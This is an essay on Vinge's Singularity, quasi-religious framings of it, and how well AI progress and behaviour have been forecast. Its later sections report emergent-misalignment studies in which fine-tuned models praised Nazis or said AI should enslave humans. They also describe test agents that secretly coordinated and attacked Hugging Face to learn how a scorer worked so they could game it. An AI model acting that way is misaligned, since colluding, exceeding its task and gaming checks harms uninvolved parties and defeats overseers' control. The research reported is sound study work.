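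Vinge did sometimes use religious language. In the 1996 essay attached to his replies, he wrote that the main players of the posthuman era would be "as gods compared to us" and suggested that their world might turn out to be "the transcendent nature dreamed of by many brands of philosopher". In 1993 he had also argued that if the Singularity could happen, it would, because competition would drive people towards it. By September 1998 he was less certain. In a message to the mailing list, he ranked the possible outcomes from most to least likely, with a very fast takeoff first. He thought programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of large systems, so he ranked no Singularity at all second, which would be unusual for someone who believed in a prophecy.

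### Yudkowsky's allegiance

The comment Yudkowsky sent to Hanson in 1998, when Yudkowsky was 18, comes much closer to a statement of faith. He warned readers that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He claimed that every intelligent species goes through a Singularity unless it destroys itself first. He called the final stage the "Techno-Rapture", after the belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. He said that the Singularity was unavoidable and good, though he admitted that he could not be sure it was good.

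He also responded to the worry that the new minds might do something terrible. He argued that superintelligent minds would think of every rational objection themselves, so if they exterminated people, they would have reasons that the victims would accept if they were intelligent enough to understand them. Nothing the new minds did could count against this view, because even mass killing would be taken as a sign of their wisdom. Many religious people use much the same argument to reconcile God's goodness with suffering.

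Yudkowsky did give an argument, which assumed that more intelligent minds would discover moral truths and act on them. He concluded that programmers should not give an AI arbitrary goals such as serving humans. Following that rule could be disastrous if intelligence does not by itself make a mind good. A critic can find this mistake by examining the assumption, without comparing Yudkowsky to a preacher.

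Yudkowsky gave up the view within a few years. The Singularity Institute had begun as an attempt to build superintelligence quickly, but less than a year after its founding he started to worry that great intelligence would not make a machine benevolent. In autobiographical posts in 2008, he wrote that he had once believed any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and concluded that this belief could have led him to destroy the world. He later became one of the best-known campaigners for stopping the development of superintelligence.

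The comparison with religion continued after he changed his mind. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, applies Geraci's analysis to current claims about AI, including warnings that a superintelligence will outwit and kill everyone. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* traces how visions of a posthuman future have ranged from utopias to warnings of catastrophe. But a warning that everyone will die fits only part of Geraci's description, because it offers no heavenly world or purified bodies. It resembles both prophecies of doom and ordinary warnings about floods and epidemics.

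### What a resemblance can show

In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds". Horgan thought engineers should work on problems such as poverty and climate change instead. Kurzweil replied that his forecasts came from data on the growth of computing. His data may not support his conclusions, but he was right to answer with evidence, because how someone came to believe a claim does not determine whether it is true.

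Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. Some physicists distrusted the theory partly because it sounded like the biblical creation. In 1965 astronomers reported a faint microwave glow from every part of the sky, which some physicists had predicted from the theory, and most of the remaining doubters accepted it. The American preacher William Miller, by contrast, convinced thousands of followers that Christ would return by 22 October 1844. Both beliefs suited a religious outlook, and people learned by observation whether each was right.

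The philosopher Diane Proudfoot compares traditional doctrines of resurrection with the belief that a future AI could give people eternal life as software. She explains the appeal of this belief with a psychological theory that people adopt such beliefs to control their terror of death. She grants that this explanation does not falsify the Singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies religion. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen agrees with her about the parallels but objects to her arguments about whether a software copy of a person would be the same person. He thinks these arguments depend on fine distinctions that make no practical difference.

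The more appealing an idea is, the less its popularity should count as evidence that it is true. Suppose, using made-up percentages, that an attractive idea would win devoted followers 80% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Someone who started with even odds and then learned that the idea had such followers should raise their confidence only to 57%. If an unattractive idea would win followers 50% of the time if true and only 5% of the time if false, the same discovery should raise their confidence to 91%. Similarly, the fact that many clever people believe in a coming Singularity is weak evidence for it if they would also like it to be true.

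Vinge relied on intuition for the strong unknowability claim, and a person's wishes can shape their intuition without their noticing. Vinge suspected that his own had. In his reply to Brin, he wrote that he had probably entered the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". He added that any thinker who denies having such a bias is deceiving himself. But the premise that technical progress could produce superhuman minds doesn't depend on Vinge's intuition in the same way, because other people can test it by trying to build such minds.

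Yudkowsky's comment moved Vinge, but he noticed that it presented the Singularity as both good and inevitable. In his reply, he wrote that this "classic combo" had helped many ideologies win converts whether or not they were true. The combination is persuasive because people don't want to resist a change they think is good, and see no point in resisting if they also think it is inevitable. But the two claims need separate evidence, since faster computers may make superhuman minds more likely without making them kinder. Vinge added that such a doctrine is sometimes true, and that people should compare their scenarios with events as they happen.

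### Flattery

Brin noticed that dreams of transcendence often come with contempt for ordinary society, which tends to be unkind to "bright philosophers, or nerds". That September, for example, Michael Lorrey wrote to the mailing list that he and others on it could imagine greater things for humanity than "the average broom pusher" could. He thought that to some people its members were already beyond the Singularity, and he assured those who fell behind that there would always be niches for them. He offered no evidence that people on the list were better at forecasting than anyone else.

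The flattery affected Lorrey's argument. He concluded that nobody would ever reach the Singularity because he assumed that people's foresight would improve as fast as the world grew more complicated. This was easier to believe for someone who already felt that he saw further ahead than other people.

Bell and Taillandier find a more respectable form of the same attitude among both socialist and liberal transhumanists, who give scientific or economic elites a special role in choosing humanity's future. In 1924 Haldane, a biologist, called the biologist the "most romantic figure on earth". People who run AI companies have a financial reason to think similarly. If their product is about to transform history, investors should want a share of it and governments should listen to them. Even when they warn that the product could be dangerous, they are telling investors that it is powerful.

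Vinge's claim is not very flattering to people, since it compares them with goldfish and dogs. But enthusiasts can feel flattered to be among the few who saw the change coming, or to belong to the generation that brings it about. That is a reason to be sceptical when they praise their own foresight or say that outsiders are not equipped to judge them, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could be more intelligent than a person.

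### "The Will of God"

Sandberg thought the most dangerous version of the idea was the transcension, in which humanity passes into a posthuman state, because people found it overwhelming. He complained that many discussions ended when somebody said nothing could be predicted about the world after the Singularity, just as some religious believers end a discussion by saying "It is the Will of God". Either answer fits every question, so there seems to be nothing left to find out. Sandberg also feared that people who saw the change as destiny would feel helpless.

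Hanson quoted Sandberg's comparison when he complained that "unknowable" had become a mental block. He asked Vinge to rebuke his fans, many of whom regularly scolded people for trying to analyse the later world. Bostrom agreed about the mental block and added that the strong claim would leave people with no reason to plan. The "Defeatist Hypothesis", which Nielsen argued against, expresses the same attitude, holding that prediction is pointless because technology will do whatever physics allows. Nielsen replied that people could still learn a great deal from unsolved problems in physics, economics and computer science. He also thought that Vinge's view required machines to dominate every area of life where human superiority had mattered, which he doubted.

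Vinge defended speculation as vital if the takeoff was soft, though he did not directly rebuke his fans. In a transition lasting years, people would repeatedly have to decide which machines to build and how far to trust them, and thinking about these choices in advance could prevent fatal mistakes. Forethought could matter just as much before a hard takeoff, because if everything changed within hours, the decisions people had already made might be the only ones that affected the outcome.

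His other replies also show that the idea had not stopped him from thinking. To tell which scenario was unfolding, he suggested watching how engineers built very large systems. He would bet that progress would stall if they kept specifying every step in advance, but he thought the Singularity was probably on its way if they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology. Today's leading AI systems are closer to the biological methods, because they are neural networks that engineers train on examples instead of programming step by step. He also named lasting unemployment caused by technology as a sign of the Singularity.

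The complaint that the idea ends inquiry therefore applies to some of Vinge's followers more than to Vinge. It does not refute the strong claim, since a discouraging claim can still be true. But people who accept the claim and stop making forecasts will never discover that some of their forecasts would have been right.

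## How well have AI progress and behaviour been predicted so far?

Many people kept making forecasts, and some can now be checked. The record can show whether people are better at predicting how capable AI will become than at predicting what it will do. It can't show directly what happens to forecasts after the Singularity, because none of the AI systems involved is a superintelligence in Vinge's sense.

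### Vinge's dates and signs

In a 1993 essay, Vinge wrongly predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. His wider range of 2005 to 2030 has held so far, but its later limit can't be tested until 2031. Good's 1965 forecast was worse, because he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

Vinge also listed signs that the Singularity was approaching. The most successful was a turn to biological methods of building software. In 1998 he wrote that, if this turn came, the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms in "ten or fifteen years", that is, between 2008 and 2013. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and many researchers then switched to training large networks on examples. Researchers now even describe these systems in the vocabulary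 of psychology. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) measured AI models on 24 traits, including spitefulness and power-seeking, and compared the results with studies of human personality. Vinge's prediction has been borne out, and it was fairly bold, because in 1998 engineers specified nearly all large software step by step.

Vernor Vinge expected automation to replace "higher and higher level jobs". This has happened with tasks, but it is unclear whether it has happened with whole jobs. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions were still secondary, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If AI has not yet replaced researchers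 at a company that builds it, it has probably replaced few people in comparable jobs elsewhere.

Vinge predicted lasting technological unemployment, as opposed to jobs moving from one sector to another. This has not been borne out so far. The US unemployment rate stayed between 4% and 5% throughout 2025, about three years after ChatGPT appeared. But job losses in particular occupations may not show up in a national rate, and a few years are too short to show whether unemployment will last.

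Vinge thought another sign would be that the best research groups no longer had crippling shortages of skilled people. This hasn't happened either. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which suggests that good researchers are still hard to find.

It is unclear whether ideas now spread faster, because nobody has a good measure of it. Vinge's idea took far longer to catch on than the eighteen months he thought typical in 1993. He published it in 1983, and the head of a leading AI company did not tell the public that we had passed the event horizon until 2025. But Vinge was right that the idea would become common before the singularity itself.

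Vinge also predicted that if the Singularity was not coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex chip design. Processor clock speeds stopped rising around 2005, but mainly because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers responded with chips that did many calculations at once, which later suited neural networks very well. Someone who watched only clock speed would have wrongly concluded that progress in computing was ending.

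Most of these signs are a weak test of Vinge's theory, because someone who expected ordinary technical progress would also have predicted more automation. They also concern the years before the Singularity, when he thought forecasting would still work.

### How far trend lines have worked

Forecasters have had some success predicting the general level of AI ability by extending trends. Epoch AI's index of benchmark results has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Adding 15 points a year gives about 166 for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. A point may not represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the index, so the steady rise doesn't show that intelligence grew at a constant rate.

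METR gives AI models tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's length by how long it took the people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's data from 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, but with more recent models it has doubled about every four. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 11-fold at the first rate and 64-fold at the second, so a forecaster who correctly predicted exponential growth could still be wrong about the result by a factor of about six.

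In May 2026 METR warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable because its set of tasks contained too little work of that length. It published a new version on 20 November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

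Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR estimates its longest new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set. Timing people on a task that takes months is slow and expensive, so if the trend continues, METR will have to rely more on such estimates. The uncertainty in its results will then grow even if the models improve smoothly.

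The update also included tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on mathematics or code by automatically rewarding correct answers, but this is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the argument that AI is a normal technology, told reporters that the weak results on open-ended work did not surprise him. A trend measured on tasks with checkable answers therefore can't be extended to every kind of work.

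### Forecasts that were too high and too low

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. In November 2026, one critic said its timeline was too fast, and another writer said events were ahead of it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the scenario overestimated the speed of AI progress. He compares it with figures OpenAI released about real research work inside the company. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed successfully 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either the scenario or METR's trend would predict. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy problems because a program has to be able to mark the answers, whereas real work is messy.

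The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that events are several months ahead of the scenario. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) relies on METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed about 80% of the extra speed to AI's help with the research, so that help alone would have made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. METR's estimate is also higher than the assessments from September suggested.

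Naam and Mowshowitz can both be right, because they look at different companies and use different measures. Anthropic's models could be improving quickly on well-defined problems while OpenAI's staff still struggle to hand messy ones over to AI. Both arguments also depend on what the companies disclose. Naam has four months of OpenAI's data and almost nothing from Anthropic. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

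Secrecy also helps to explain why Epoch AI's index looked steady while Anthropic sped up. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. An outside forecaster using public models would have seen a smooth line and had little reason to doubt it. This is an ordinary limit on prediction, which more openness would remove.

The Anthropic figures give Vinge some support. He expected old trends to fail once machines drove progress, and machines that are still mostly assistants may already have changed one. But people can still measure and extend a trend that has become twice as steep. METR's investigators saw nothing likely to stop progress over the next twelve months, although they said their view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation and that they were not confident in it.

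### A result that experts did not expect

People have done worse at predicting how AI models behave. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, published the best-known example in February 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they found it.

The group was studying how much language models can report about themselves. It first trained models on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. The models then described themselves as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although those words were not in the examples. Next the researchers trained GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 examples in which someone asked for simple computer code and received code with an unmentioned security flaw.

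As expected, the model learned to write insecure code. When the researchers asked it to rate its own alignment, or how well its conduct fits human values, it gave itself 40 out of 100. They then asked it harmless questions, and in some answers it praised Nazis, recommended dangerous activities or said that AI should enslave humans. They called this effect emergent misalignment and ran further experiments to test what had caused it.

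| What the model was trained on | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | Malicious 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and 5.9% on a larger set |
| Secure code for the same requests | No misalignment |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for in order to teach | No misalignment |
| Number sequences containing 666, 911 and similar figures | Malicious, when the format of the question resembled the training data |
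| Bad medical or financial advice (a different research group) | Malicious about 40% of the time |

In the teaching examples, the model produced the same flawed code, but the code deceived nobody because the user had asked for it. The deception, rather than the bad programming, seems to have spread to other subjects.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that, before publishing, the study's researchers asked AI safety researchers how surprising they would find various possible results. Those surveyed rated the actual results "highly surprising". This is better evidence than asking people afterwards whether they had expected the results, because most of us overestimate what we would have guessed.

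Within weeks, Evans (2025) suggested an explanation in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. A helpful assistant would be unlikely to give a beginner flawed code without saying so, but a malicious one might well do it, so each training example pushes the model slightly towards being malicious. The model could learn to be malicious only when writing code, but the examples don't reward it for behaving well elsewhere. Evans called this explanation a gloss and listed predicting such behaviour in advance as an open problem.

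He also reported that the malicious answers increased gradually during training, in step with the insecure code. The change surprised people even though it was smooth. Vinge imagined something like this in 1993, when he wrote that the event setting off the Singularity might surprise even the researchers, who would protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

Evans found the effect stronger in GPT-4.1, a newer model, than in GPT-4o. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on four families of models, including a large one from 2026, and alignment still fell in all four. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the extent of the misalignment varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the training helped to predict which questions would get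 misaligned answers.

### Learning to forecast behaviour

If emergent misalignment was surprising only because it was new, forecasts should have improved once people knew about it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 5,000 questions. Each asked whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a specific kind of bad behaviour, such as flattery or deception.

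The forecasters were AI models. In a balanced test, where guessing gets half the answers right, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%. Models asked to predict their own behaviour did worse than chance. So a model that can do days of skilled work may still be unable to predict how a small amount of training will affect it.

A more structured method did better. An AI model reads the training data and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how common the behaviour was in earlier experiments and how often the model showed it before training. This method was right 69.7% of the time. Given one case where the bad behaviour increased and one where it did not, it gave the first a higher chance of an increase about 80% of the time.

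The researchers fitted the formula to twelve weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using training data that had not been used to fit it. Predicting stronger models from weaker ones is a small version of the problem that superhuman minds would pose, and the method passed, though not by enough to rely on. The five strongest models were still far from superhuman, and the researchers measured their behaviour with multiple-choice questions. The models' answers may not match what they do in conversation or when they act on their own.

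Hunter and colleagues looked for general rules about how training one trait in a model affects its other traits. They strengthened one trait at a time in three models and measured how the others changed. They scored several methods for predicting these side effects on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking and 0 means none.

| Method of prediction | Correlation with the real side effects |
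|---|---|
| Give other models the same training | 0.71 |
| Instruct the model to show the trait, without training it | 0.58 |
| Ask Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Use the way the traits go together in people | 0.32 |

Human psychology was some help in predicting how training would change the models' behaviour, but it was sometimes misleading. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable, but training the models to cooperate made them less agreeable and less caring towards users, and more willing to carry out harmful requests. Training them in virtue ethics made them more spiteful. The researchers conclude that such effects remain "hard to predict".

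The best method of prediction was to run the experiment on a similar model. That works well when a similar model exists and a bad result does little damage. To predict how the first superhuman mind would behave, people could experiment only on less capable ones.

### Errors without a goal

Predicting behaviour from motives works only if a motive explains the behaviour. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong thing or because they behave inconsistently. They gave each model the same problem at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

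error = bias² + variance

Bias is error that repeats on every attempt, like a clock that is always ten minutes slow, while variance is error that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A value of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and 1 means its failures have no consistent direction.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Among attempts at the same problem, the longer ones were also more incoherent, although about equally accurate, so the pattern was not only due to hard problems taking longer.

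Larger models became more coherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. A model's errors can become more incoherent even as it improves. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06. Its total error is 0.10, and 60% of that is variance, the incoherent part. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03 is more reliable, with a total error of 0.04, but 75% of that error is incoherent, so its remaining mistakes are harder to explain by any goal.

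The researchers expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a bad goal. If they are right, someone who knew a system's goals perfectly still couldn't predict many of its individual failures, but could predict how often it would fail, as insurers do with car crashes. This is the opposite of the chess example, in which a player can predict the result but not the moves.

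The study covers models from 2025 and tasks where everyone agrees on the right answer. Hägele and colleagues also warn that the conclusion could reverse if training rewards something different from what developers want. In that case, more capable models would make fewer random mistakes, and most of their remaining mistakes would come from consistently pursuing the wrong target.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

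In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out a series of actions on their own. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had nothing to do with the test. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and written reasoning, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

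The agents were meant to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The test's developers had unknowingly given many of them impossible tasks, and these agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They expected an automatic scorer to check whether they had reached the answer by the intended route, so they thought an answer obtained another way would be useless. About 700 agents then joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented the check the agents expected.

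The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the others. Their conduct over several days looks more like the exception Hägele and colleagues had described than like random error. In that exception, an AI system consistently pursues a badly chosen target, which here was a passing score. Sharing information may have made the agents more coherent, since the same study found that combining many attempts reduces variance.

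Theorists had foreseen this in a general way. Omohundro's argument implies that agents with very different tasks will seek the same useful means, and information about the scorer was useful to all of these agents. But nobody is known to have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves and attack an uninvolved company over a check that did not exist. One of the three investigators titled her Planned Obsolescence post about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A forecaster would have needed to know about the faulty tasks and the agents' false belief, which OpenAI's own staff did not know about in time.

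The motive was easy to understand afterwards, since students who face an impossible exam also want to know how it will be marked. The attack therefore surprised people in the way that Popper thought new discoveries always would, and it gives little support to Vinge's claim that people will understand less. The investigators could explain the attack because the agents had written their reasoning in language that people can mostly read. But there was so much text that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.
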